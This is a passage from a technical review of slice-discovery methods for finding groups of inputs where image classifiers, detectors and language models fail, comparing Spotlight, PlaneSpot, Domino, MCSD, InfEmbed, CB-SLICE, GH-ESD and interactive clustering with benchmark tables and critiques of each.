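which is 1 at the ball's centre $\mu$ and falls to zero at its edge. The number $\tau$ sets how wide the ball is. Spotlight moves and resizes the ball to make the weighted average loss (a measure of how wrong the model's answers are) as high as possible. The weights must add up to at least a minimum $S$, since otherwise the ball would shrink onto the single worst image. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the recorded loss of the images it has already picked out and searches again.

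Spotlight doesn't have to put every image in a group, and a group can include several classes. On Amazon reviews, it picked out reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, a method that takes features from a separate network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. A decision tree then splits the images by one feature at a time, and the images in each final branch form a group.

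### Discovery rates

Plumb and colleagues repeated the test with photographs. For COCO, they trained networks to recognise animals, vehicles or furniture, and mislabelled regions such as zebras or elephants with people. They kept the 65 of 90 configurations in which the network learned all the planted failures. In a smaller test with OpenImages, another large photograph collection, they trained networks to tell birds from other animals, and each planted region was one kind of bird.

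The table gives discovery rates, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | Synthetic images | COCO | OpenImages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision threshold | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coverage threshold | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.48 (0.05) | 0.61 (0.05) |
| Spotlight | 0.79 (0.03) | 0.14 (0.04) | 0.56 (0.04) |
| Domino | 0.64 (0.04) | 0.38 (0.05) | 0.57 (0.05) |
| Barlow | 0.43 (0.04) | 0.09 (0.03) | 0.39 (0.05) |

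False discovery rates on the synthetic images were low, from 2% for PlaneSpot to 9% for Spotlight. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate them for COCO, because a group that matches no planted region might still be a real failure.

All the methods found far fewer regions in COCO than in the drawings, even with looser thresholds. Some of the drop may come from the settings, which Plumb and colleagues had tuned on drawings. The OpenImages rates look better, but there a method counted as having found the chickens if it collected only just over 30% of them.

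PlaneSpot has the highest rate in every column. Its lead over Domino is 10 percentage points on COCO but only 4 on OpenImages, which is less than the standard error of either rate. Yu and colleagues compared four methods on a different benchmark, and PlaneSpot usually came last.

These rates depend on the embedding as well as the clustering. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the network's own embedding instead of CLIP's, Domino's discovery rate on the synthetic images rose from 64% to 80%. This closed two-thirds of its gap to PlaneSpot without any change to the clustering algorithm. The reason may be that CLIP represents photographs better than drawings of striped squares.

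### Plain k-means

SpotCheck has no results for plain k-means, but *CB-SLICE* tests it on four image datasets, each with two known failure regions. The score is precision at ten, which uses only the ten images that belong most strongly to each group. Each true region is matched to the group with the most images from that region among its ten, and the score is the average share of those ten images that come from the matched region.

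With ordinary networks, k-means scored between 0.05 and 0.20. Spotlight did about as badly. GEORGE scored between 0.33 and 0.64, and Domino scored between 0.44 and 0.75. A score of 0.05 means one of the 20 images came from the right region.

*CB-SLICE* attributes the low k-means scores to the algorithm's use of similarity alone, without the model's errors. That is probably part of the explanation, but GEORGE also relies mainly on similarity and did much better. GEORGE clusters each class separately, which removes the large differences between classes. The score may also disadvantage k-means. If the ten images are those nearest the centre, they won't include images from a small region that k-means has absorbed at the edge.

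### Which regions are harder to find

In SpotCheck, when a network had more regions, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Most earlier tests planted only one region per network, so their results were probably too optimistic.

The design of SpotCheck may exaggerate this effect. If two regions were too similar, the same set of images could have two equally good descriptions, and a method could be penalized for returning the wrong one. To prevent this, Plumb and colleagues required any two regions to have different values for at least two features. With only six to eight features available, this forces the regions to use many of the same ones. They acknowledge that each added region is more closely related to the earlier ones, which could make the regions easier to merge.

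Narrower regions were also harder for every method except Spotlight. In COCO, the effect of narrowness was at first hard to separate from the effect of the number of regions, because networks often failed to learn the narrower ones. Of the regions that Plumb and colleagues planted successfully, 54% were narrow when there was one per network, but only 40% when there were three. They therefore trained more networks, varying only one factor at a time, and both trends generally held. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when there was a single broad region, and PlaneSpot did better when there were several.

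Results also varied with the properties that defined a region. All the methods had more trouble with regions that depended on whether the square was above the middle of the picture. In general, the choice of properties affected PlaneSpot and Spotlight less than Domino and Barlow, which use another model's embedding.

Settings had some of the largest effects. In the tuning runs, Barlow's discovery rate was 7% with a tree three levels deep and 48% with eleven levels. Spotlight's depended on the minimum size of the ball, as a share of the data:

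| Minimum size | Discovery rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 49% |
| 1% | 88% |
| 2% | 88% |
| 4% | 48% |

The middle two settings have the same average, but Plumb and colleagues found that they differed considerably in how well they recovered regions with five, six or seven features. The sizes of the regions may explain this. A seven-feature region holds about 1.6% of the images with squares, so a ball that must hold at least 2% has to include other images. A ball of 1% fits inside the region, but Spotlight then needs several to cover a five-feature region, which holds about 6%. As with DBSCAN's radius, one setting may not suit all of a model's failure regions.

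d'Eon and colleagues had no true regions to tune against. They tried sizes from 0.1% to 10%, found that small balls were too selective to show any common theme and large ones too inclusive, and settled on 2% for images.

### Where the missed images went

Plumb and colleagues also traced what happened to the images in the regions that each method missed. Some were in a group that counted towards their region, but the region still fell short of 80% coverage. "Merged" images were in a group made up mostly of images from two or more failure regions, like the zebras in group 4. "Impure" images were in groups with too many images from outside any failure region. The method left the remaining images out of its groups.

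| Method | In a group that counted | Merged | Impure | Not returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 57% | 42% | 0% |
| Spotlight | 46% | 33% | 4% | 13% |
| Domino | 38% | 36% | 24% | 0% |
| Barlow | 15% | 39% | 44% | 2% |

Spotlight found nearly half the images in the regions it was counted as missing. When PlaneSpot missed a region, it missed it completely. It merged these regions with each other slightly more often than it put them in groups of ordinary images.

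Merging could come from the clustering algorithm or from an embedding that never separated the regions. To find out which, Plumb and colleagues inspected ten maps, as described earlier, from configurations in which merging accounted for at least half of the images in missed regions. They could easily separate the planted regions by eye on eight of the ten, so they attributed the merging to the clustering.

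This is the closest SpotCheck comes to direct evidence for human refinement. The true regions were known, the algorithm had failed to separate them, and the researchers looked at the same map the algorithm had used. The CelebA case was weaker evidence because GEORGE had clustered a different compression of the data.

This evidence is still limited. The 95% Wilson interval for eight out of ten is 49% to 94%, and the ten configurations were chosen because PlaneSpot had merged regions in them. Plumb and colleagues did not report a similar inspection of the impure groups, which held 42% of the images, so it isn't clear whether a person could have separated those.

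The researchers looked at the maps themselves, and they don't report hiding the true regions from the viewer. A user would have to guess which gaps mattered, and the colours might not help much, because the network has low confidence in the correct answer in all the planted regions.

No one drew region boundaries by hand, so there is no human discovery rate to compare with PlaneSpot's 88%. PlaneSpot missed 12% of the regions, and 57% of the images in them were merged, so by a rough calculation merging accounts for about 7 of those 12 percentage points. A person who split every merged group perfectly would raise the discovery rate only to about 95%. There is more room for improvement on COCO, where PlaneSpot missed about half the regions, but Plumb and colleagues don't break down those misses in the same way.

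Plumb and colleagues also compared visual inspection with only one algorithm. They did not try a density-based method, which might have followed the gaps too if the gaps were as clear as they describe.

### Are planted regions like natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues say this is an open question. They mislabelled every training image in a region because less extreme methods were unreliable. In separate tests on 50 configurations, the network learned all the intended failures in 36 configurations when half the labels in the regions were wrong, but in only five when 30% were wrong. Leaving the regions out of the training data never worked, because the networks did about as well on combinations they hadn't seen as on the others.

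Natural failure regions seldom come from wrong labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed 13 examples from earlier research and attributed seven to misleading correlations (such as the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs), five to kinds of input that were rare in the training data, and one to wrong labels.

Domino's own benchmark includes all three causes, with 1,235 models trained on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the planted regions, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The test measured only precision, so a method could succeed by finding a group that covered only a small part of the region.

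How much the choice of embedding mattered depended on what caused the failure region. On photographs, using the network's own embedding gave a precision at ten almost 15 points lower than using CLIP or BiT, but the gap was much smaller for regions caused by correlations. A network that relies on chest drains probably represents them in its embedding, while a network that has seen few examples of a rare kind of input may not represent what makes that kind different. SpotCheck's networks had to learn each planted region to get it wrong, so PlaneSpot's 88% is probably too high an estimate for natural regions, especially rare ones.

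Natural regions may not be distinct enough to count. *HiBug2* (2025) defines regions by combinations of tags, such as an object's colour and pose. Fixing one region also improved the model's performance on others that shared some of its tags, so several regions may have the same cause.

### A test on language models

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, used naturally occurring failures. They took questions that already had topic labels and looked for topics on which a language model did badly. The questions were the maths and health parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 4,900 school maths problems from MathCAMPS, which are labelled by curriculum standard, such as solving linear equations in one variable. A topic counted as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of the questions on it wrong.

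Every model tested had such patterns. GPT-4o had only one in MathCAMPS, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6%.

They then hid the topic labels and tried to recover the patterns with four methods. "Direct" prompts GPT-4o to find what all the questions the model got wrong have in common. D5 uses GPT-4o to compare the wrong answers with the right ones. IntegrAI clusters embeddings of the questions, uses a language model to describe each cluster, and refines the description using similar questions from outside the cluster. Mapper Graphs runs DBSCAN on overlapping parts of the embedding, links clusters that share questions, and merges linked clusters if merging captures the errors better.

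Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well the best description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings were very close to those of a human judge. The table shows the average scores.

| Questions and model tested | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | No score |
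| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| MMLU maths, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Stringham and colleagues checked some descriptions by hand and found that those with a score of 4 usually had enough detail, while those with a 3 often left out something important and could mislead. By that standard, IntegrAI never recovered the patterns well. Direct prompting, which doesn't use clusters, did better in five of the seven cases. Mapper Graphs had both the highest and lowest scores in the table, so the results don't show that clustering in general does worse than prompting.

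The scores also measure clustering and description together, so a low score could mean either that the clusters mixed several topics or that the language model described good clusters badly. The models, including the GPT-4o that wrote the descriptions, are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models might describe the same clusters better.

The high scores on MMLU maths are less impressive than they look because GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly enough on all five subjects for each to count as a failure pattern. A method could therefore score well by listing the subjects that appear among the wrong answers, without finding any group of maths questions on which the model did worse than on the rest.

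## Can better algorithms find these regions without people?

When clustering misses a failure region, the algorithm may be minimising the wrong quantity, or the embedding may not capture what sets the region apart. Researchers can ask a person to redraw the boundaries, but they have also tried changing what the algorithm minimises or changing the embedding. Some look for groups that fit a description instead of grouping points by distance.

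### Searching a graph for connected errors

Yu and colleagues argue that earlier methods promote coherence only indirectly, by clustering. Their method, Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery (MCSD), searches directly for a closely connected group of images with high losses.

MCSD links each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the CLIP embedding. It then gives every image $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which measures how far the image belongs to the group, and chooses the weights that maximise

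$$\sum_{i} w_i l_i+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i}w_i\le\alpha n$$

Here $l_i$ is the model's loss on image $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the ten nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The first sum is larger when the group contains more errors, and the second is larger when more of its members are neighbours. The number $\lambda$ balances the two sums, and $\alpha$ limits the group to a share of the $n$ images. This is a quadratic programme because the second sum multiplies pairs of weights, and MCSD solves it with a standard solver.

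If the model gives an image's correct class a probability of only 10%, the image's loss is about 2.3. With $\lambda=1$, adding that image to a group it has no links to raises the total by 2.3. An image that the model classifies correctly with 90% confidence has a loss of only about 0.1, but if it has links in both directions with five members, adding it raises the total by 10.1. MCSD therefore adds correctly classified images from a failing area before isolated errors. This makes it less likely to return only the mistakes from a region, as in the example of zebras with people.

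The graph lets MCSD find oddly shaped groups that k-means can't. Suppose 200 failing images form a ring, and each image's ten nearest neighbours are the five on either side of it. The whole ring then has ten links per image, the highest possible number, even though images on opposite sides are far apart. Density also matters less, because MCSD doesn't use the length of a link. The members of a sparse group have as many links as those of a dense group, provided they are each other's nearest neighbours.

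MCSD also doesn't need a gap around the region. In the earlier example of 10,000 evenly spread photographs with a failing corner, HDBSCAN would return everything as one cluster. Compact patches of the same size have roughly the same number of links wherever they are, so MCSD would find the corner by its higher losses.

Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on dcbench, the benchmark that came with Domino. They used the 886 publicly available problems and looked for the worst-performing planted region in each. The table shows precision at ten.

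| Cause of the failure | Problems | MCSD | Domino | Spotlight | PlaneSpot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare kind of input | 118 | 61.1% | 52.5% | 28.7% | 18.1% |
| Misleading correlation | 520 | 47.4% | 36.2% | 32.3% | 26.1% |
| Wrong labels | 248 | 60.6% | 51.7% | 43.2% | 29.4% |

MCSD leads Domino by 9 to 11 percentage points for all three causes. For rare inputs, the lead is larger when measured by average precision (52.4% against 37.7%), which takes more of the ranking into account. PlaneSpot's low scores are harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues appear to have given every method the CLIP embedding, whereas PlaneSpot's designers used the classifier's own embedding.

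The links seem to help MCSD find errors as well as make the group coherent. On the blond faces in CelebA, the classifier's accuracy on new photographs in the group was 27.8% when $\lambda$ was 0 and 18.1% when it was 0.8. Some isolated errors are probably chance mistakes, so a group chosen only for high losses generalizes less well to new photographs. When $\lambda$ was 3, accuracy rose to 45.1%, presumably because connectedness then outweighed high loss in choosing the group.

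### A fixed group size

The size limit causes a problem for small regions, because MCSD always selects as many images as the limit allows. Yu and colleagues prove that adding an image always raises the total, since losses are positive and links never reduce it.

With 3,056 blond faces searched and a limit of 5%, the group has about 153 images. If the true region has only 50, at most a third of the group can belong to it. The rest will be other hard images, or neighbours that happen to have many links to the group. A viewer may still recognise the region in the top ten images, so precision at ten can be high even when most of the group lies outside the region.

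In their own results, the group's accuracy rose from 19.2% with a limit of 1% to 33.8% with 5%, 48.9% with 10% and 67.7% with 30%, compared with 76.4% for all the blond faces. A limit of 0.5% also worked poorly, giving 46.2%. MCSD trains a small classifier to find the group in new photographs, and the 15 images at that limit were probably too few to learn from.

Yu and colleagues set the limit from experience, at 5% for datasets of fewer than 5,000 examples and 1% for larger ones. This rule gives a group of 245 for a dataset of 4,900 images, but a group of 51 for a dataset of 5,100. Nothing about the model's failures justifies this drop, and Yu and colleagues leave a better way of choosing the size to future work.

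MCSD can't return a region larger than its size limit in one piece. If the limit were 100 images, it could return half of the 200-image ring and lose only a few links at the two ends, leaving an average of 9.7 links per image instead of 10. It then removes that half and searches again for more groups, so the other half may come back as a separate region.

MCSD's output is still useful once someone has identified what it shows. Yu and colleagues recognised one group as blond men, used CelebA's gender labels to collect more photographs of them, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%. Adding the same number of random photographs instead raised it to 42.4%.

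### Grouping errors by their cause

One simple way to change the embedding is to include more of the image. Yan and colleagues built VISLIX's embedding from both an object and its surroundings because the object alone may not explain the error. In one example, only the wider crop showed that some barrels were in a motorcycle sidecar.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) makes a more fundamental change by defining a group as coherent if the model is wrong about its members for the same reason. The method searches the training data for that reason. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example would change if the model were retrained without a particular training example. Two test examples are similar if the same training examples helped or harmed the model's answers on both.

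A full list of influences would be as long as the training set, so their method, InfEmbed, compresses it to an embedding of 100 numbers and runs k-means on that. A simplified version that uses only the classifier's last layer shows what changes. The similarity between two examples is then

$$(y-p)^{\mathsf T}(y'-p')\;\times\;x^{\mathsf T}x'$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $p$ is the model's predicted probabilities, and $x$ is the ordinary embedding. The second factor compares what the inputs look like to the network, and the first compares the mistakes.

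With two classes, $y-p$ is (0.01, −0.01) if the model is 99% sure of the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer only a 10% chance, $y-p$ is (0.9, −0.9), which is 90 times as long. Confident correct answers therefore end up close to zero, whatever the images show, while the errors stay far from it. K-means absorbed the small region in the earlier example because splitting the large cloud reduced the total more. If that cloud consists of inputs that the model handles well, splitting it now reduces the total very little. Unlike ordinary k-means, Wang and colleagues' version also normalises the centres in each round, but confident correct answers still have little effect on where the centres go.

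On dcbench, InfEmbed had a higher precision at ten than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and cause. For rare kinds of natural image, InfEmbed scored 65% and Domino 40%. Yu and colleagues measured 52.5% for Domino in the same category, so the two papers' tests must differ, and InfEmbed's higher score doesn't show that it is better than MCSD.

The strongest evidence that the embedding matters comes from changing the clustering algorithm. On a version of SpotCheck, Wang and colleagues found 91% of the planted regions with k-means, 92% with DBSCAN and 89% with spectral clustering, which divides up a graph of similar points. Once the embedding separates the errors well, the choice of algorithm seems to matter little. InfEmbed's lead over other methods in this test is less certain, because Wang and colleagues used only some of SpotCheck's features yet reported exactly the same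 scores for Spotlight, Domino and Barlow as Plumb and colleagues published for the full test.

Members of a group may share a cause of error without sharing a describable property. InfEmbed grouped ImageNet photographs of vine snakes with those of analogue clocks. All the training examples that most harmed these predictions contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. Someone who saw only the group would probably call it incoherent, but knowing the cause could help a developer more than a tidy description would.

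Using the mistakes so directly also has a drawback, because it can produce groups that contain only mistakes. Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to a model that sorts news articles into four topics with 93% accuracy. The model was right on only 3% of the 452 articles in nine of the groups. One of these groups held 45 business articles, all of which the model had classified as world news, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may react to the name of any country. As in the zebra example, the group includes no correctly classified articles, so it can't show how often the model fails on business articles that name a country.

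A developer can use SemSlicer, the tool in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), to test a hypothesis that slice discovery has suggested. It aims to collect all the examples that fit a written criterion.

### Splitting until a group is bad enough

InfEmbed users must choose the number of groups with little basis for the choice. Wang and colleagues therefore added InfEmbed-Rule, which lets users set a maximum accuracy and a minimum group size instead. If a group meets both conditions, the algorithm returns it. If the group is too small, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise, it splits the group with k-means, usually into three, and repeats the process on each part.

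Here is a made-up example with a maximum accuracy of 40% and a minimum size of 25, the values Wang and colleagues used for ImageNet.

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 900 | 80% | Split into A, B and C |
| A | 500 | 92% | Split further |
| B | 340 | 71% | Split into D, E and F |
| C | 60 | 32% | Returned |
| D | 200 | 90% | Split further |
| E | 110 | 48% | Split further |
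| F | 30 | 27% | Returned |
| Part of E | 20 | 0% | Discarded |

Ordinary k-means with a large *k* might have broken group C into pieces to isolate group F. Recursive splitting can return regions of different sizes because it stops at a different depth in each part of the data. However, it discards the 20 images in the last row, even though the model got all of them wrong. An early split can also cut a region of 40 into two groups of 20, and the algorithm would then discard both because it never merges groups.

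On ImageNet, InfEmbed-Rule returned 25 groups containing 954 images in total, on which the model's accuracy was 34.9%. It is unclear what share of the model's errors these groups contain, because the paper describes the test set as 5,000 images in one place and as 50 images from each of 1,000 classes, or 50,000 images, in another. The share would be about 40% with 5,000 images and about 4% with 50,000.

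In another test, Wang and colleagues added an artificial mark to all the training X-rays from one age group, so that a network would learn to rely on it. With each of the three kinds of mark they tried, the worst group returned consisted of unmarked X-rays from that age group, and about 80% of the most harmful training examples had the mark. This is a useful clue for a developer, but someone still has to notice what those X-rays have in common.

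### Splitting too far and merging back

Another way to handle clusters of unequal size is to create too many on purpose and then merge some. Brodinova and colleagues developed this approach for collections of images, sounds and videos. The merging step is meant to rejoin large groups that k-means has split, as it did in their two-dimensional example.

Their algorithm takes the two closest clusters and finds the closest pair of points between them. It then checks whether each point would fit in the other cluster using the local outlier factor, which is the average density around a point's neighbours divided by the density around the point itself. The factor is about 1 for a point inside a cluster and much higher for an isolated one. If both points fit, the algorithm merges the clusters, and it repeats this until no pair passes. Each decision depends on nearby points, so the algorithm can build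 a crescent-shaped cluster from short pieces.

Brodinova and colleagues tested it on 241 sound recordings in ten groups, three of them large and seven of one to four recordings each. Among the methods that kept the large groups reasonably intact, it identified the small groups best. In tuning tests, starting with k-means did little better on the small groups than putting every recording in its own cluster, so they started with a hierarchical method instead.

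The results may not carry over to larger datasets. The formula for the number of starting clusters, $10\log n$, gives about 55 clusters for 241 recordings, averaging four or five recordings each. For 10,000 images it gives about 92 clusters, averaging more than 100 images each. A region of ten images could then be absorbed into a larger cluster in the first step, and merging clusters later can't separate it.

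A bigger problem for slice discovery is that the merging rule doesn't take the model's errors into account. The first step might isolate the failing corner of the evenly filled area by chance, but the second step would merge it back in because the corner is as dense as its surroundings. To find failure regions, the method would have to compare clusters' error rates before merging them, and those rates are unreliable for small clusters.

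### Replacing distance with concepts

Like all the methods so far, *CB-SLICE* depends on a measure of closeness, but it uses a space where each direction stands for a named concept. It works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the class only from those concepts.

The method first changes one predicted concept at a time, measures how much the class prediction changes, and keeps the concepts with the largest effects. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the model's scores for those concepts, using only the images the model got wrong. Two additional terms favour groups whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. The method describes each group by the concepts that would most change an image's membership in it.

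The table covers one way of training these models. It gives precision at ten and the share of each whole returned group that belongs to the matching true region.

| Dataset | *CB-SLICE*: top ten | Best other method: top ten | *CB-SLICE*: whole group | Best other method: whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 (Domino) | 0.70 | 0.25 (HiBug2) |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 (Domino) | 0.66 | 0.51 (HiBug2) |
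| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.83 (GEORGE) | 0.76 | 0.69 (GEORGE) |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.50 (HiBug2) | 0.90 | 0.56 (HiBug2) |

The comparison favours *CB-SLICE* because it clusters only errors. The true regions make up a larger share of the errors than of all images, so its groups start out purer.

The other advantage is that the concept lists contained the answers. Waterbirds tests whether a model confuses land birds and water birds on the wrong background, and the list included the background. In MNIST-Sum, where the model adds two handwritten digits, a planted region was pairs of ones that were not red, and the researchers had added "red" as a concept. With such a list, you could calculate the accuracy for each concept directly, much as you could find the blond men in CelebA using the gender column.

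*CB-SLICE*'s more interesting findings go beyond the planted regions. In MNIST-Sum, it found that the model often misread a 3 on the right as a 2. In Waterbirds, it traced one group of errors to land birds that the model wrongly classified as medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. The background alone does not fully explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

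If the list lacks the concept that distinguishes a region, though, *CB-SLICE* has no direction along which to separate it. It would need a concept for people to separate the gloves without people, and one for water to separate the underwater tench. The method also can't analyse an ordinary network directly. Developers would have to train a concept bottleneck model, possibly on top of the existing network, and the new model's mistakes may differ from those of the network they wanted to test.

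Someone must also choose the number of groups. The paper suggests increasing it until the training loss stops improving, which happened at five to ten groups on MNIST-Sum. This is more principled than guessing, but the researchers show it for only one dataset.

### Testing written guesses

Zhang et al. replace clustering with GH-ESD, a method that starts with written hypotheses about where an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night". A language model writes some of these hypotheses from general knowledge and derives others from captions of the dataset's images.

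A vision-language model then looks at each marked object and answers whether the hypothesis applies. GH-ESD turns the model's scores for the two possible answers into a number between 0 and 1:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the hypothesis describes a real failure region, errors should become more common as $c$ increases. GH-ESD takes the objects with $c$ above 0.5, sorts them, and fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window. It keeps the hypothesis if the slope in any window is above 0.2.

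Taking the steepest slope is risky when windows are small. The paper suggests discarding windows with fewer than five objects, but even with five objects, scoring 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, a single error on the last one would give a slope of 20. The windows in practice were probably wider, since one reported example has a slope of 1.32. Zhang et al. also tried a rank correlation with a correction for testing many hypotheses. Its results were about as good, so the approach doesn't seem to depend on using the steepest slope.

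To test GH-ESD, Zhang et al. built a benchmark from about 12,000 images. Three experienced researchers studied the errors of several detectors and defined 21 failure regions for detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these regions and to 21 more for another task. GH-ESD's precision at ten was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags, and 0.28 for FACTS, a clustering method. Zhang et al. had to adapt FACTS by marking a whole image as wrong if any box in it was wrong, which probably put FACTS at a disadvantage.

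GH-ESD also gave people much less to read than HiBug2. It returned 102 hypotheses, of which 74% were related to a true region, and they covered 90% of the true regions. HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% were related to a true region, and they covered 71% of the true regions. The same language model that wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses also judged these matches.

GH-ESD's hypotheses from general knowledge scored 0.62 on their own, while those from the dataset scored only 0.21. Much of the method's success therefore came from guesses that a language model could make without seeing the data. Experts and language models probably think of many of the same difficulties, such as darkness or objects hidden behind others, so a benchmark of expert-defined regions suits this method well but is a weaker test of whether it can find failures that nobody would have guessed.

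Zhang et al. also made the benchmark unusually clean by replacing the detectors' answers with the correct ones for every object outside the defined regions. A real detector makes many mistakes outside such regions, and these could produce false trends.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, two older image benchmarks, GH-ESD's top ten images all came from the right region, a score of 1.00. But Domino also scored 1.00 on Waterbirds in this comparison, whereas it scored between 0.53 and 0.72 in the *CB-SLICE* tests. Results from different papers can't be ranked together, even if the dataset and the measure have the same names.

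GH-ESD doesn't need the members of a region to be near each other, so it is promising for the scattered frisbees. A person or language model only has to write "frisbee without a dog or person". Small regions remain statistically difficult. For example, the hypothesis about cars largely hidden by trees was inconclusive because too few objects matched it. Zhang et al. acknowledge that no list of hypotheses is guaranteed to be complete, and they call for integrating automatic search more closely with human reasoning.

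### What each method still needs

None of these papers tested its method on the gloves, frisbees and ties that Plumb and colleagues saw on their maps, so the table is a prediction based on how each method works.

| Method | Small and tight | Blurred edge | Scattered | Several patches | What someone has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCSD | Yes, but diluted below the size limit | Yes, but the limit sets the edge | No | Possibly together | Group size and a description |
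| InfEmbed-Rule | Yes, above the minimum size | Partly | Only if the errors share a cause | Only if the errors share a cause | Accuracy and size thresholds, and a description |
| Over-clustering and merging | Yes, if the first step isolates it | No | No | Separately | Number of starting clusters, and a check of the errors |
| *CB-SLICE* | If the concepts cover it | If the concepts cover it | If the concepts cover it | If the concepts cover it | A complete list of concepts |
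| GH-ESD | With enough examples | Yes, through the score | If a hypothesis describes it | If a hypothesis describes it | Hypotheses and thresholds |

MCSD can put separate patches in one group because it doesn't require links between them. That would help with the ties, but MCSD could just as easily join two unrelated failure regions that both fit within the limit. Someone would have to look at the pictures to tell which had happened.

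These methods mostly need people to supply descriptions, hypotheses, thresholds and group sizes, rather than hand-drawn boundaries. Language models can now write many of the descriptions and hypotheses, and thresholds are quick to set. The right group size is harder to supply because it depends on a region that nobody has found yet. If MCSD returns 153 images and only 50 share a property, a person could remove the other 103 without knowing the group size in advance.

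## How can a person refine a group's boundary, and what has this recovered?

The simplest way for a person to correct a group found by the algorithm is to remove the images that don't belong. A person can also outline points on a map, split a group, merge two groups, or add missing images. With other tools, the person answers questions, such as whether two images belong together or whether an image has the property that defines the group.

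### What each operation can repair

A user can outline a group by drawing a loop around its points on a map. This can recover a small, tight region that k-means merged into a larger cluster, if the map shows it. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021) used such outlines to compare how clearly 12 mapping methods separate clusters. Participants saw every point in grey, because colour would have interfered with their judgments. If a map is coloured by the model's confidence, the user's outline may follow the model's mistakes instead of a gap between two kinds of image.

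A user can split a group when the algorithm has merged two failure regions, or merge groups when one region lies in several patches. For example, a user who finds cats in ties in one group and ties on hangers in another can merge the two groups, however far apart they are on the map.

Adding and removing images one at a time is slower, but it works wherever the images are in embedding space, so it suits the scattered frisbees. A text search can suggest which images to add.

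A user can also specify that two images must be in the same group or in different groups, and the algorithm then looks for a grouping that respects these constraints. Each constraint directly affects only two images, though. If a user links a photograph of a cat in a tie to one of a tie on a hanger, the algorithm may put those two photographs together and leave the rest of both patches apart.

Nobody has measured how well each operation repairs each shape of region, so the table gives the likely effects.

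| Operation | Small and tight | Blurred edge | Scattered | Several patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlining on a map | Yes, if visible | Arbitrary cut | No | One patch at a time |
| Splitting | Yes | Arbitrary cut | No | Not needed |
| Merging | Only if in pieces | Only if in pieces | Only if in pieces | Yes |
| Adding or removing images | Yes | Yes, judging by content | Yes, slowly | Yes |
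| Linking or separating pairs | Partly | Partly | Many pairs needed | Partly |
| Answering questions about single images | Yes, given a first example | Yes, judging by content | Only if the embedding captures the property | Needs an example from each patch |

### Requesting a split or a merge

In *Local algorithms for interactive clustering* (Awasthi, Balcan and Voevodski, 2013), the user says which group to split or which two groups to merge, and the algorithm works out the new boundary. It changes only the named groups, so the rest of the user's work stays intact.

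The algorithm first builds a tree by starting with each image in its own group and repeatedly joining the two groups with the highest average similarity until one group is left. To split a group, it finds the place in the tree where the group's members first separate and divides them there. To merge two groups, it looks for the smallest branch that contains enough of both. The images in that branch become a new group, and any others stay where they were.

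Awasthi and colleagues prove that this reaches the grouping the user has in mind if the true groups are *stable*. For any part $A$ of a true group $C$, and any set $A'$ of images from another true group, stability requires

$$S(A,\,C\setminus A)>S(A,\,A')$$

where $S$ is the average similarity between two sets. Every part of a group must therefore be more similar to the rest of its own group than to any set of images from another group.

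Under this assumption, the number of split requests is at most the number of extra true groups inside the returned groups. A returned group that mixes images from three true groups needs two splits. The limit on merge requests is

$$2(\delta_u+k)\,\log_{1/(1-\eta)} n$$

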